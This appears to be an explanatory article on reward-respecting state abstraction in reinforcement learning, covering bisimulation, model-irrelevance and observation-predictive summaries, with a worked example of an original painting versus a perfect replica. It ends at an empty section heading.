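# Reward-respecting state abstraction and the merging of histories that differ in value

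## What does it mean to merge histories, and why would an original and its replica be merged?

State abstraction, in artificial intelligence, replaces a detailed description of a situation with a coarser one. An agent's record of everything it has seen and done soon becomes too long to learn from, so the agent works from a summary. It treats two pasts with the same summary as the same when it decides what to do. Researchers have proposed several rules for which pasts may share a summary. Some of the best known take reward into account and let two pasts share a summary only if they are equally good for the agent now and lead to the same things.

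People often care about an object's provenance, meaning where it came from and what happened to it. A collector may want an original painting and not a copy, even if no test could tell them apart. The two differ only in their pasts, which the agent's summary shortens. A rule that respects reward may protect values of this kind, depending on what the agent stores and when it learns what is rewarding.

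### Agents, histories and hidden states

The theory belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act from a numerical signal called the reward. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, describes a cycle in which, at each time step, the environment gives the agent an observation (such as a camera image) and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The history is the full record of observations, rewards and actions so far, and the agent's choice of action may depend on any part of it.

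In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) leave rewards out of that record because they assume the agent cannot see its reward while choosing what to do. Baisero and Amato (2021) defend this choice in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*. They argue that a reward is a device for ranking behaviours by how well they solve a task, and that designers often have it during training but not once the agent is at work. Leaving rewards out matters a lot when the value in question concerns the past.

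The agent aims for a large total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ⋯. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts for about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step forever totals 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value at a history is the average discounted total from there on.

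The easy case is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Here the agent sees a state at each step, and the probabilities of the next state and of the reward depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. Hutter's example is chess against an opponent with fixed habits: the position on the board is enough, and how the pieces got there makes no difference. (Almost none. The right to castle depends on whether the king has moved.)

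In most situations, the agent can't observe the full state. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, an underlying state still follows the Markov rule, but the agent receives only observations that depend on that state. Baisero and Amato use the example of the load/unload problem, in which an agent walks left and right along a corridor of five cells. It earns a reward for taking on a load at one end, if it doesn't already have one, and for dropping the load at the other end. It can tell the two ends apart, but the three cells in between look alike, and no observation shows whether the agent is carrying anything. The problem therefore has ten underlying states but only three observations. In the middle cells, the agent can't tell from the current observation alone where it is or whether it has a load, but it can work out both if it remembers which end it last visited and the steps it has taken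 since.

The full history is always enough to serve as the agent's state. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) describes the history in a POMDP as playing the role that the state plays in an MDP. An agent that already has a correct model of the underlying states can also reduce its history to a belief, which is the probability of each underlying state given that history.

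### Why an agent has to merge histories

An agent that lives a single life never sees the same full history twice, because its history gets longer at every step. It therefore cannot learn by counting what happened the last time it had the same history. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, gives this as a reason to group histories together. There are also far too many possible histories. With 4 actions and 10 possible observations, each step can go 40 ways, so ten steps allow about 10¹⁶ histories. Agents built on large language models have the same problem in practice. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the full record of an agent's interactions always suffices as a state, but that it grows with the length of the task and can contain a lot of redundant information.

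An abstraction is a function φ that maps every history to one of a smaller set of abstract states. If φ(h) = φ(h′), the abstraction merges h and h′. The agent then uses the same estimate of what comes next and the same choice of action for both.

Merging histories often loses no useful information. Hutter's 2009 paper gives some examples besides chess. In classical physics, the last two positions of an object are enough to predict its path because together they fix its velocity. In a series of independent trials, such as tests of a drug on one patient after another, the number of times each result has come up is enough, and the order is irrelevant. Setting φ(h) = h also loses no information, but it is useless because it merges no histories, so every abstract state still occurs only once.

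A summary could keep whatever helps predict future observations. A test is a possible future sequence of actions, each followed by an observation. Let p(q | h) be the probability that the observations in test q occur if the agent takes the actions in q after history h. Two histories h and h′ are equivalent for prediction if p(q | h) = p(q | h′) for every test q, however long. An observation-predictive state is a summary that keeps only these probabilities.

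Two lines of research lead to this idea. Baisero and Amato use predictive state representations, which store the probabilities of a limited set of core tests and calculate the probabilities of all other tests from them. The number of core tests required never exceeds the number of underlying states. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) uses causal states, which are formed by merging all histories that have the same predicted future. No coarser grouping predicts the future as well.

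A summary of this kind has a convenient property. Suppose the agent has all the probabilities p(q | h), then takes action a and sees observation o. The new probabilities follow by division:

p(q | hao) = p(aoq | h) / p(ao | h)

Here hao is the old history with the new action and observation added, and aoq is the test that begins with that action and observation and continues with q. The agent never has to go back to the full record. The formula's drawback is that if two histories agree on every test now, they will still agree after any further action and observation that can occur, so nothing the agent sees later can distinguish them.

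The other advantage of merging histories that predict the same observations is that it doesn't require a reward. Observations arrive at every step, while rewards may be rare, and a summary learned from observations alone might work for many tasks. Whether it works for all of them depends on what determines the reward. Zhang and colleagues define reward as a function of observations and actions, so histories that predict the same observations also predict the same future reward, and merging them loses no information about reward.

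Baisero and Amato let the reward depend on the underlying state, and they prove that for some POMDPs no function, linear or otherwise, then gives the expected reward from the predictive state and the action. Their example is a corridor with ten underlying states, of which the core tests distinguish only the five positions. Suppose one agent reaches the middle cell from the loading end with a load, and another reaches it from the unloading end with nothing. Whichever way they walk, they will see the same things. An observation-predictive state therefore merges their histories, although walking to the unloading end earns a reward only for the agent with the load.

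(The names in this literature can mislead. Ni and colleagues use "observation-predictive abstraction" for something stricter, a summary that must predict the expected reward as well as the observations.)

### Originals and exact duplicates

Hutter's 2009 paper uses the example of a robot with a camera, whose summary of the past need only predict the next image approximately. How accurate the prediction has to be depends on the robot's task. Small differences in the image don't matter for driving a car, but for someone buying a painting, Hutter writes, "it makes a huge difference in price whether it's an original or a copy". He adds that only a summary φ that loses nothing would be sure to keep every feature that might matter, but such a φ would defeat the purpose of summarizing.

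Hutter's painting is an easy case, though. The original and the copy differ in nuances of the image, so a good enough camera can tell them apart. The agent also observes a price that reflects the difference, so a summary that predicts observations well has to keep whatever predicts the price. The origin of a famous forgery can also affect its price. Jarrett (2012), in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, recalls *The Disciples at Emmaus*, which sold as a Vermeer in 1937 and collapsed in value after the forger Van Meegeren was revealed to have painted it.

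A perfect replica is a harder case, because it yields the same observations as the original under every future course of action, including sending it to a laboratory or auctioning it. Psychologists have studied whether people still value the two differently, and on the whole it seems that they do.

*Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), by Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom, reports two studies with a machine that appeared to copy objects. The machine was a conjuror's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped in the duplicates. The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* gives some of the results for the children, who were three to six years old. A quarter of the children asked to copy the toy or blanket they took to bed every night refused, and most of the others wanted the original back. Children were more willing to accept a replacement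 for a toy that was merely a favourite. In the other study, six-year-olds who were told that a metal goblet had once belonged to the Queen thought it was worth more than its copy, while those who were told it was special because it was silver thought the copy was worth just as much.

In *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014) asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine a machine that makes exact duplicates. About 60 of them read that the machine had copied a famous artist's painting worth $1 million. They estimated the monetary value of the original and the duplicate, and rated how much they would like to own each and whether it belonged in a museum. Averaged into a score out of 100, the Americans' answers came to 75.8 for the original and 38.5 for the duplicate. The Indians' answers came to 69.9 and 57.0, a smaller but still statistically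 significant gap. A second experiment with 609 people, measuring only monetary value, found the same pattern.

Part of the explanation is that people value how a work came about. *Art and authenticity* (2012), a set of five experiments by George Newman and Paul Bloom, traces the premium on originals to the creative act behind a work and to physical contact with the artist. Jarrett describes one of the experiments, in which 180 participants valued two paintings of the same covered bridge. Those who heard that two artists had happened to paint the same scene gave the pictures similar values. Those who heard that one artist had copied the other valued the copy less and the first picture more. Both groups saw the same pair of pictures, so the difference came from what they were told about the pictures' origin.

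Money is an awkward measure here. Liao, Meskin and Fletcher (2020) point out in *The Vanity of Small Differences* that a person who prices a painting may be guessing what other people would pay for it. They instead asked 286 visitors to an exhibition of Grayson Perry's tapestries about artistic quality. Visitors who felt that the tapestries held something of Perry's essence rated them higher. This is only a correlation, because trying to vary what visitors had in mind about how the tapestries were made had little effect, but it does not depend on guesses about what people would pay.

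Some evidence suggests that originals are no better to look at than reproductions. In *Is a "Real" Artwork Better than a Reproduction?*, Specker, Fekete and colleagues pooled 11 results on responses to real artworks and reproductions, and found a modest advantage for the real ones (a standardised difference of 0.32). But most of the studies had shown the originals in a museum and the reproductions in a laboratory. Only three avoided this, and the advantage seemed to disappear once the analysis took it into account, though Specker and colleagues think it is too early to conclude that there is none. This need not conflict with the other findings. A person can want the original on the wall without expecting to enjoy looking at it any more than looking at a copy, and a summary built for predicting experience is likely to drop that sort of preference.

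### The painting case

Suppose a picture hangs on a wall. Before the agent's first step, a fair coin decides whether someone swaps the original for a perfect replica, and the other picture goes into storage. At the first step, the agent sees whether the swap took place. From then on, every observation is the same view of the picture on the wall, whatever the agent does.

At each step, including the first, the agent has two actions. "Keep" leaves the pictures where they are. "Exchange" swaps the picture on the wall with the one in storage, for a penalty of 0.2. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step that begins with the original on the wall, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the basic version, the agent does not see its rewards as it goes along, because they would be a further observation that reveals which picture is the replica.

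After the first observation, the history is either h_N, in which the agent saw no swap, or h_S, in which it saw one.

| | h_N (no swap) | h_S (swap) |
|---|---|---|
| On the wall | original | replica |
| Every later observation | the same picture | the same picture |
| Reward for "keep" at this step | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for "exchange" at this step | 0.8 | −0.2 |

If every observation in a test q is of the wall with the picture on it, then p(q | h_N) = p(q | h_S) = 1, whatever actions q contains. If q contains any other observation, both probabilities are 0. Every test has the same probability after either history, so an observation-predictive state merges the two histories, and by the division rule they stay merged. All later histories fall into the same group too, because an exchange doesn't change the observations either, so the agent's summary stays the same after the first observation.

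The merging is exact. The compressed model predicts every later observation with certainty, so no further observations could show that anything is missing from it. The full history determines which picture is on the wall at every step. It is the original if there was no swap and the number of exchanges so far is even, or if there was a swap and the number is odd. One bit can track this, set by the first observation and flipped at each exchange. The agent loses that bit because it doesn't help predict any later observation, not because the agent lacks memory.

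A belief would preserve the distinction between the original and the replica if a designer had written "original on the wall" and "replica on the wall" into the model as separate underlying states. The belief would then give probability 1 to the original after h_N and to the replica after h_S. But the designer would have to know already that the difference mattered. When a model learns its own states from the stream of observations, two states that generate identical observations forever are redundant, and any preference for smaller models favours merging them.

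The two histories in the table do differ in the reward for each action. The rewards are 1 and 0 for "keep", and 0.8 and −0.2 for "exchange". Hutter's 2009 scheme compresses everything except rewards, on the grounds that they are always relevant to an agent whose goal is to maximise them. Bisimulation, the best-known criterion of this kind, merges histories only if their rewards agree.

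## How do bisimulation and model-irrelevance decide which histories to merge?

Two situations with the same immediate reward may differ in value, because one may lead to higher rewards later. Bisimulation therefore also compares where each action leads. Researchers adapted the idea to MDPs from process algebra, a branch of computer science that studies when two processes behave alike.

### The two conditions

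The definition is simplest for an MDP with finitely many states. Sort the states into blocks, so that each state is in exactly one block. Let R(s, a) be the reward for action a in state s, and let P(B | s, a) be the probability that the next state is in block B. The grouping is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same block meet two conditions for every action a:

- Reward condition: R(s, a) = R(t, a)
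- Transition condition: P(B | s, a) = P(B | t, a) for every block B

Dean and Givan (1997) used these conditions in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* to shrink planning problems before solving them. Later authors usually start from Dean and Givan's 2003 paper with Matthew Greig.

If s leads to s₁ and t leads to t₁, the transition condition holds as long as s₁ and t₁ are in the same block, even if they are different states.

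The same definition works for histories. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, P(B | h, a) is the total probability of all observations o for which the longer history hao falls in block B. Hutter, whose histories include the rewards, writes the condition in terms of the map φ:

P_φ(s′r′ | ha) = p(s′r′ | sa) for every history h with φ(h) = s

The left side is the probability of the next abstract state s′ and reward r′ given the full history. The right side replaces the history with the abstract state s. The equation means that once the agent knows s, the rest of its past makes no difference to these probabilities.

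Definitions differ on how closely rewards must match. Suppose one history leads to a reward of 1 for certain and another to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability. Hutter's condition keeps them apart because the probabilities of the rewards differ. Ni and colleagues compare only expected rewards, so they would allow the merger if what comes next also matched for the two histories. An agent that maximises its average total reward loses nothing by this. Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009), in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, compare the whole reward distribution because features other than the mean, such as the variance, may matter.

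A model-irrelevance abstraction is a map φ that merges histories only if they meet the two conditions, where the reward condition uses expected rewards. Many authors use "model-irrelevance" and "bisimulation" interchangeably, as Hanna does in lecture slides at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* treats them as different criteria and describes bisimulation as the coarser one.

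### A circular definition

The transition condition is stated in terms of blocks, which the definition is supposed to determine. A cleaning robot shows how this works. The floor of its room is dirty or clean, and the wallpaper is red or blue and never changes, so there are four states. The robot can sweep or wait. It receives a reward of 1 for each step that begins with a clean floor, and sweeping subtracts 0.3.

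| State | Reward for sweeping | Reward for waiting | Chance of a clean floor after sweeping | Chance of a clean floor after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty, red | −0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Dirty, blue | −0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Clean, red | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Clean, blue | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

The two dirty states have the same rewards, but they meet the transition condition for sharing a block only if the two clean states also share one, because sweeping takes the red room to "clean, red" and the blue room to "clean, blue". Likewise, the clean states can share a block only if the dirty states do, because waiting sometimes takes each clean state to the dirty state of its own colour. Merging only one pair therefore fails the test, but merging both pairs passes it.

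The definition is therefore a test for a complete grouping, and doesn't directly determine whether two particular states belong together. Keeping all four states separate also passes. This grouping is the identity relation, which always passes because each state is compared only with itself. It is useless, like φ(h) = h, because it merges nothing.

The coarsest grouping that passes merges as much as the two conditions allow. Dean and Givan prove that there is exactly one, because any two groupings that pass can be combined. Two states are linked if they share a block in either grouping, and all states connected by a chain of links form one new block. Each new block is made up of whole blocks of both original groupings, so linked states have the same probability of entering it, and they also have the same rewards. Both equalities hold along the chain, so the combined grouping passes too. Combining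 every grouping that passes gives the coarsest one, and two states are bisimilar if they share a block in it.

### Partition refinement

Merging one pair at a time gets stuck on the cleaning robot, so Dean and Givan work in the opposite direction. Their algorithm starts with blocks that may be too large and splits them:

1. Put two states in the same block exactly when they have the same reward for every action.
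2. Look for a block whose members have different probabilities of reaching some block under some action. Split it so that the members of each part have the same probability.
3. Repeat step 2 until no block needs splitting.

For the robot, the first step produces a dirty block and a clean block. Both dirty states reach the clean block with probability 0.9 after sweeping and 0 after waiting. Both clean states reach it with probability 1 after sweeping and 0.8 after waiting. Neither block needs splitting, so the algorithm stops there, and the resulting two-block model omits the wallpaper colour. A summary that had to predict the robot's camera images would need to keep the colour.

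Now suppose the blue wallpaper sheds flakes, so that when the robot waits, a clean floor in a blue room stays clean with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8. The rewards haven't changed, so the algorithm begins with the same two blocks. This time the clean block splits, because its states have different chances of staying clean. The dirty block then splits as well, because sweeping takes "dirty, red" to "clean, red" with probability 0.9 but never takes "dirty, blue" there. All four states end up separate. The reward still doesn't depend directly on the wallpaper, but the wallpaper affects how often the robot will be rewarded.

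A distinction may also matter in some states and not in others. Dean and Givan give an example with eight states defined by three yes/no variables, A, B and C, where the reward depends only on A. The algorithm ends with three blocks: one where A is true, one where A is false and B is true, and one where both are false. It therefore never separates states by C, and separates them by B only when A is false.

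The algorithm never has to undo a split. Each current block B is a union of final blocks. Two states in the same final block reach every final block with the same probability, so they also reach B with the same probability. States that reach B with different probabilities must therefore be in different final blocks. Each split adds at least one block, so there are fewer splits than final blocks.

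Each split may still take a lot of computation. When logical formulas over many variables describe the blocks, finding the coarsest grouping is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Faster methods can split more than necessary, which makes the resulting model larger than it has to be. Dean and Givan show that a policy that is optimal in this larger model is still optimal in the original problem.

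### Why optimal values and policies carry over

An abstraction gives the agent a smaller model to plan with. For an arbitrary abstraction, the reward of an abstract state is a weighted average of the rewards of the states merged into it, and, as Hanna's slides note, someone has to choose the weights. Under bisimulation the weights don't matter, because the merged states all have the same reward.

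With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy in the robot's two-state model, which leaves out the flaking wallpaper, is to sweep a dirty floor and leave a clean one alone. This policy is worth about 7.85 starting from a clean floor and 6.66 from a dirty one. Solving the full four-state problem gives the same policy and the same two values, whatever the condition of the wallpaper.

Dean and Givan prove that an exact solution of the reduced model always gives an exact solution of the original. Hutter proves the same for histories, with an argument that works even though no history ever repeats. Let Q\*(h, a) be the average discounted total if the agent takes action a after history h and acts optimally from then on, and let V\*(h) be its value for the best action. Let q\*(s, a) and v\*(s) be the corresponding quantities in the small model. The proof considers the largest gap between the two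 models:

δ = the largest value of |Q\*(h, a) − q\*(φ(h), a)| over all histories and actions

This is finite because the rewards are bounded and later ones are discounted. If the action values differ by at most δ, so do the values of the best actions, V\*(h) and v\*(φ(h)).

The value of an action is the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

Q\*(h, a) = Σ P(o′r′ | ha) [r′ + γV\*(h′)]

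The sum runs over every possible next observation and reward, and h′ is the longer history. Replacing V\*(h′) with v\*(φ(h′)) changes the sum by at most γδ, because the discount factor multiplies this term. The expression in brackets then depends on the observation only through the abstract state it leads to, so we can add the probabilities of all observations that lead to the same abstract state. By Hutter's condition, these totals are the probabilities p(s′r′ | sa) in the small model, so the sum is now exactly q\*(s, a).

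So for every history and action, Q\* and q\* differ by at most γδ. This bound also applies to the largest gap, δ, so δ ≤ γδ. With γ = 0.9, for example, a largest gap of 1 would have to be at most 0.9, which is impossible. Since γ is less than 1, δ must be 0.

Merged histories therefore have the same action values and the same best actions. An agent that treats them alike can do as well as one that uses every detail of its past. Ni and colleagues add that merged histories have the same expected reward at every future step under any fixed sequence of actions, so two histories stay separate even if their expected rewards first differ ten steps from now. All of this holds only for the reward used in the merging conditions.

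### Conditions for a learned summary

Partition refinement needs a finite list of states and known probabilities. An agent that learns from its own history has neither, so it usually trains a neural network to produce the summary z = φ(h), its latent state. Ni and colleagues set out four conditions that this summary might satisfy. Each requires the summary to predict something as well as the full history would.

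| Condition | Equation | What the summary is enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction | E[r ∣ h, a] = R_z(φ(h), a) | predicting the expected reward |
| Next-latent prediction | P(z′ ∣ h, a) = P_z(z′ ∣ φ(h), a) | predicting the next summary |
| Next-observation prediction | P(o′ ∣ h, a) = P_o(o′ ∣ φ(h), a) | predicting the next observation |
| Recurrent update | φ(h′) = ψ(φ(h), a, o′) | computing the next summary once the new observation arrives |

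Reward prediction and next-latent prediction together are equivalent to model-irrelevance. In control theory, a summary of history that satisfies both conditions is called an information state. Ni and colleagues take these conditions from a 2022 paper by Subramanian and colleagues.

Next-observation prediction and the recurrent update together imply next-latent prediction. If the summary gives the probability of each observation, and each observation determines the next summary, then the summary also gives the probability of each next summary. The reverse doesn't hold, because the robot's two-block summary predicts its own next value perfectly but can't predict the colour in the next camera image.

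Next-latent prediction alone doesn't require the summary to contain any information. If φ maps every history to the same constant c, the next summary is always c, so the prediction is always right. Partition refinement has the same weakness if it starts without rewards, because it begins with a single block, every state reaches that block with probability 1, and the algorithm stops immediately.

Reward prediction rules out the constant map whenever expected rewards differ. For the robot, the constant map would predict the same reward for waiting on a clean floor as on a dirty one, but the true rewards are 1 and 0. If every reward were the same, the constant map would satisfy both conditions. So the transition condition can't create the first distinction between histories, only add ones that follow from distinctions the reward has already made.

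The reward doesn't need a separate model, however. Ni and colleagues prove that reward prediction follows if a summary satisfies next-latent prediction and also gives the correct optimal action values for all histories and actions. The reward can then be recovered by subtraction:

R_z(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ E[max Q(z′, a′)]

The maximum is over the next action a′, and the average is over the next summary z′. Waiting on a clean floor is worth about 7.85 to the robot. The next state is worth 0.8 × 7.85 + 0.2 × 6.66 ≈ 7.61 on average, or 6.85 after discounting. The difference between 7.85 and 6.85 is the step's reward of 1.

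This gives designers two ways to train the same kind of summary. They can train it to predict rewards and the next summary, which is called next-latent prediction, and then train a policy on top of it. Or they can train the summary and the action values together, while also training the summary on next-latent prediction. Both methods use the reward, the first directly and the second through the action values. Some well-known systems meet only some of the theorem's conditions. Ni and colleagues classify MuZero, a program that learned to play chess, Go and Atari games, as learning action values and rewards without next-latent prediction, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

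### Coarser criteria

Bisimulation often keeps more than an agent needs to act well. Walsh, Li and Littman (2006), in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise a classification of five criteria that they published elsewhere the same year. Each criterion in the table allows every merger that the one above it allows, and sometimes more.

| Criterion | Merged states must agree on | Is the best policy in the merged model optimal in the original? |
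|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | rewards and the probabilities of the next abstract states | yes |
| Q^π-irrelevance | the value of every action under every policy | yes |
| Q\*-irrelevance | the value of every action, with optimal behaviour afterwards | yes |
| a\*-irrelevance | the best action and its value | yes |
| π\*-irrelevance | the best action | not always |

Ni and colleagues extend part of this ordering to histories. They rank their strict version of observation-predictive abstraction, which must also predict rewards, as the finest abstraction, above model-irrelevance.

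Q\*-irrelevance can merge states whose rewards arrive at different times, as long as the discounted totals are the same. Suppose one state gives a reward of 0.9 now and nothing later, while another gives nothing now and 1 at the next step, whatever the agent does. With γ = 0.9, both have a value of 0.9, so Q\*-irrelevance merges them. Model-irrelevance keeps them separate because their immediate rewards differ.

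Merging histories only because they share a best action can lead to a bad policy. Suppose a corridor has two exits. The left exit leads to a room with a reward of 10. The right exit leads to an empty room, but taking it gives an immediate reward of 1. The best action in either room is to pick up whatever is there, so π\*-irrelevance merges the two rooms. Both exits then lead to the same abstract state, and the right one gives 1 more. The agent goes right and gets 1, although going left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 after discounting. The a\* criterion keeps the rooms separate because the best action is worth 10 in one and 0 in the other.

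Walsh and colleagues show the same failure in a small grid world with four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Q\*-irrelevance keeps the colour and both coordinates, a\*-irrelevance keeps only the coordinates, and π\*-irrelevance keeps only one coordinate. Planning with that single coordinate gives a suboptimal policy.

The coarser criteria can greatly reduce the number of abstract states. Hutter shows that merging histories with nearly the same optimal action values can work even when the merged process is no longer Markov, and that the number of abstract states needed has an upper limit, whatever the environment. But these criteria depend on the optimal values, which the agent usually doesn't know until it has solved the problem, whereas model-irrelevance needs only the rewards and the transition probabilities.

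### Bisimulation and the observations to come

Computer scientists call the relation behind observation-predictive states trace equivalence. If the observations don't include the reward, trace equivalence can separate states that bisimulation merges, such as the robot's red and blue rooms. It can also merge states that bisimulation separates, such as a loaded and an unloaded agent in the load/unload problem.

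Castro and colleagues include rewards in the sequences that trace equivalence compares, but it still doesn't always coincide with bisimulation. In one of their examples, where the agent can see the state, a coin toss decides whether the agent will eventually receive a reward of 1 at every step or a reward of 2 at every step. The toss happens immediately from one starting state and a step later from another. Both starting states produce the same reward sequences with the same probabilities, but bisimulation separates them because they lead to different intermediate states.

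The example has only one action, so the timing of the toss doesn't affect value. The timing would matter if the agent could choose, just before the later toss, to receive 1.5 at every step instead. After an early toss, the agent would know the result and could take the 1.5 only if it had lost, for an average of 1.75 per step. With a late toss, it would have to choose before knowing the result and could expect only 1.5 per step.

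When the agent can't see the state, Castro and colleagues compare beliefs, and they find that the result depends on the definition of bisimulation. Their weak version requires two beliefs to have the same rewards, the same probabilities for the next observation and the same probabilities for the next block. The strong version also requires each observation to lead both beliefs to the same block. Strong bisimulation merges exactly the same beliefs as trace equivalence, but weak bisimulation can merge beliefs that trace equivalence separates.

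A game with two boxes has the same structure as the counterexample. A prize is equally likely to be in the left box or the right, and both boxes stay locked until a light comes on. Under code A, a green light means left and a red light means right. Code B reverses these meanings. The agent learns at the start which code applies.

Before the light comes on, the two histories satisfy the weak conditions. No action earns a reward yet, each colour has probability 0.5, and the agent is equally likely to move to "the prize is on the left" or "the prize is on the right". But an agent that merges the histories and throws away the full record can't interpret the light. It finds the prize half the time, while an agent that remembers the code always finds it.

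This is consistent with Hutter's theorem, which assumes that the agent computes φ(h) from the full history at every step. The missing condition is the recurrent update, because the old summary and a green light don't determine the new summary. An agent that keeps only its summary therefore needs the recurrent update as well as the two conditions of model-irrelevance. Ni and colleagues state that next-latent prediction implies the recurrent update, but the game is a counterexample. Their results on reward prediction don't depend on that claim.

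## Does putting reward into the criterion keep the original and the replica apart?

Putting reward into the criterion does keep the original and the replica apart in the painting case. Partition refinement starts by grouping histories by reward, and "keep" earns 1 after h_N and 0 after h_S, so the two histories go into different blocks. Every later history joins one of these two blocks, depending on which picture is on the wall. "Keep" always leads back to the same block and "exchange" always leads to the other, so neither block needs to be split again. The two blocks preserve the one bit that an observation-predictive state loses. Without the reward condition, the algorithm never splits the histories, and h_N and h_S stay merged.

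### What the distinction is worth

An agent that knows the original is on the wall should leave it there. It then receives a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10. An agent that knows the replica is on the wall should exchange the pictures at once. It receives a reward of −0.2 now and has the original from the next step on, for a discounted total of −0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.8.

| On the wall | Value of "keep" now | Value of "exchange" now |
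|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 8.72 |
| Replica | 7.92 | 8.8 |

The table assumes that the agent acts optimally after the first action. The coin is fair, so an agent that remembers the swap can average (10 + 8.8)/2 = 9.4.

An agent that has merged the two histories does much worse. Its choices can't depend on whether the swap took place, so the original is on the wall with probability 0.5 at every step, whatever the agent does. The agent therefore earns an average of 0.5 per step, less 0.2 if it exchanges the pictures. The best policy is always to keep, which is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, while exchanging at every step is worth 3. Merging the histories lowers the agent's expected total reward by 9.4 − 5 = 4.4, or nearly half.

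If the compressed model averages the rewards of the two histories, it gives "keep" a reward of 0.5 and predicts a total of 5 for always keeping. The agent's average total over many lives will match that prediction, so nothing in the model looks wrong, even though half of the lives are worth 10 and the other half are worth 0.

The loss from merging depends on the penalty for an exchange and on how often swaps happen. If the penalty is c instead of 0.2, recovering the original is worth 9 − c, so merging loses (9 − c)/2, which falls to zero when c reaches 9. If the penalty stays at 0.2 but the probability of a swap is 1% instead of 50%, merging loses only 0.088 on average, although it still loses 8.8 in each life where a swap occurs. A designer who judged the summary by its average performance might not notice the problem.

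### Hutter's coin-flip example

Hutter's 2009 paper contains a small example in which reward requires more memory than prediction does. An agent with only one action watches a series of fair coin flips, where o_t is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Its reward is r_t = 2o_{t−1} + o_t, so the last two flips determine whether it gets 0, 1, 2 or 3. Earlier flips don't help predict later ones, so an observation-predictive abstraction merges all histories into one state. But the current state must contain the last two flips to determine the reward, which takes four states.

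(The number four depends on a simplification. Hutter's general model lets the reward depend on the previous state as well as the current one, and remembering a single flip would then be enough. Hutter notes that a larger example makes the same point in the general model.)

To choose between summaries, Hutter uses a cost function measured in bits:

Cost(φ | h) = CL(states | actions) + CL(rewards | states, actions) + CL(φ)

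CL is code length, the number of bits an efficient code needs to write something down. The first term is large if the sequence of abstract states is hard to predict, and the second is large if the states leave the rewards uncertain. The third penalises a complicated φ. The formula has no term for the observations, which Hutter regards as only indirectly important.

For a series of n independent symbols of m kinds, the code length is

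CL = nH + ((m − 1)/2) log₂ n

Here H is the entropy, the average number of bits per symbol. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a symbol that never changes. The second term is the number of bits needed to write down how often each symbol occurs. A series of n symbols determines these frequencies only to within about 1/√n, so each frequency needs about ½ log₂ n bits. Hutter breaks the full record into series of this kind, such as all the states that followed a given state and action, and adds up their code lengths.

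Let φ_k be the summary that keeps the last k flips. Hutter derives the formulas in the table and sets CL(φ) to zero. The last two columns give the totals for records of 1,000 and 20 steps.

| Summary | Number of states | Code length of states | Code length of rewards | Total, n = 1,000 | Total, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₀ | 1 | 0 | 2n + 1.5 log₂ n | 2,015 | 46.5 |
| φ₁ | 2 | n + log₂(n/2) | n + 3 log₂(n/2) | 2,036 | 53.3 |
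| φ₂ | 4 | n + 6 log₂(n/4) | 6 log₂(n/4) | 1,096 | 47.9 |

With one state, the four rewards look equally likely at every step, so each takes 2 bits to encode. With four states, encoding the next state takes 1 bit per step, and the reward needs no more bits because the next state determines it. The four-state summary therefore saves one bit per step, which is a large advantage after 1,000 steps. After 20 steps, the saving is still smaller than the number of extra bits needed to write down the larger model's probabilities, and the one-state summary is shorter overall by 1.4 bits. According to the formulas, the four-state summary becomes shorter at 25 steps, but this figure is rough because the formulas omit constant terms.

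So even a criterion that includes reward can drop a distinction when the record is short, or when it is long but monotonous. Suppose the agent in the painting case sees its rewards and exchanges the pictures at random on half of its steps. After 1,000 steps, Hutter's cost (without the penalty for φ) is about 1,027 bits for a summary that merges all histories and 64 for one that tracks which picture is on the wall. But if the agent has always kept the picture it started with, its reward has never changed. Tracking the picture then saves no bits, so merging has the lower cost once the penalty for a complicated φ is added.

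In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Murjani and Patel (2026) study when a record of behaviour is enough to distinguish two models. In one example, an agent in a maze first sees a cue, "left" or "right", and can then wait or run. Waiting produces the result of a fair coin flip, and running shows the cue again. One model of the maze stores the cue, and the other treats every observation as a coin flip. If the agent always waits, each possible record has the same probability under both models. No amount of data changes the odds between them, even though the agent passes through both of the states that the first model uses to store the cue.

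Bisimulation would distinguish the two models, because its conditions cover every action, including those the agent never takes. The agent has only its own record, which leaves those actions out. Murjani and Patel give the example of a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery, so nobody can tell from the planner's records whether delays last into the next period. Given two models and a policy, their algorithm finds an action that would separate the models if the policy's own data can't. In the maze, this action is to run. An agent that has always kept the original and sees its rewards would need to exchange the pictures once and look at the next reward. This experiment reduces value by 10 − 8.72 = 1.28, assuming the agent then exchanges them back.

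### Rewards based on appearance

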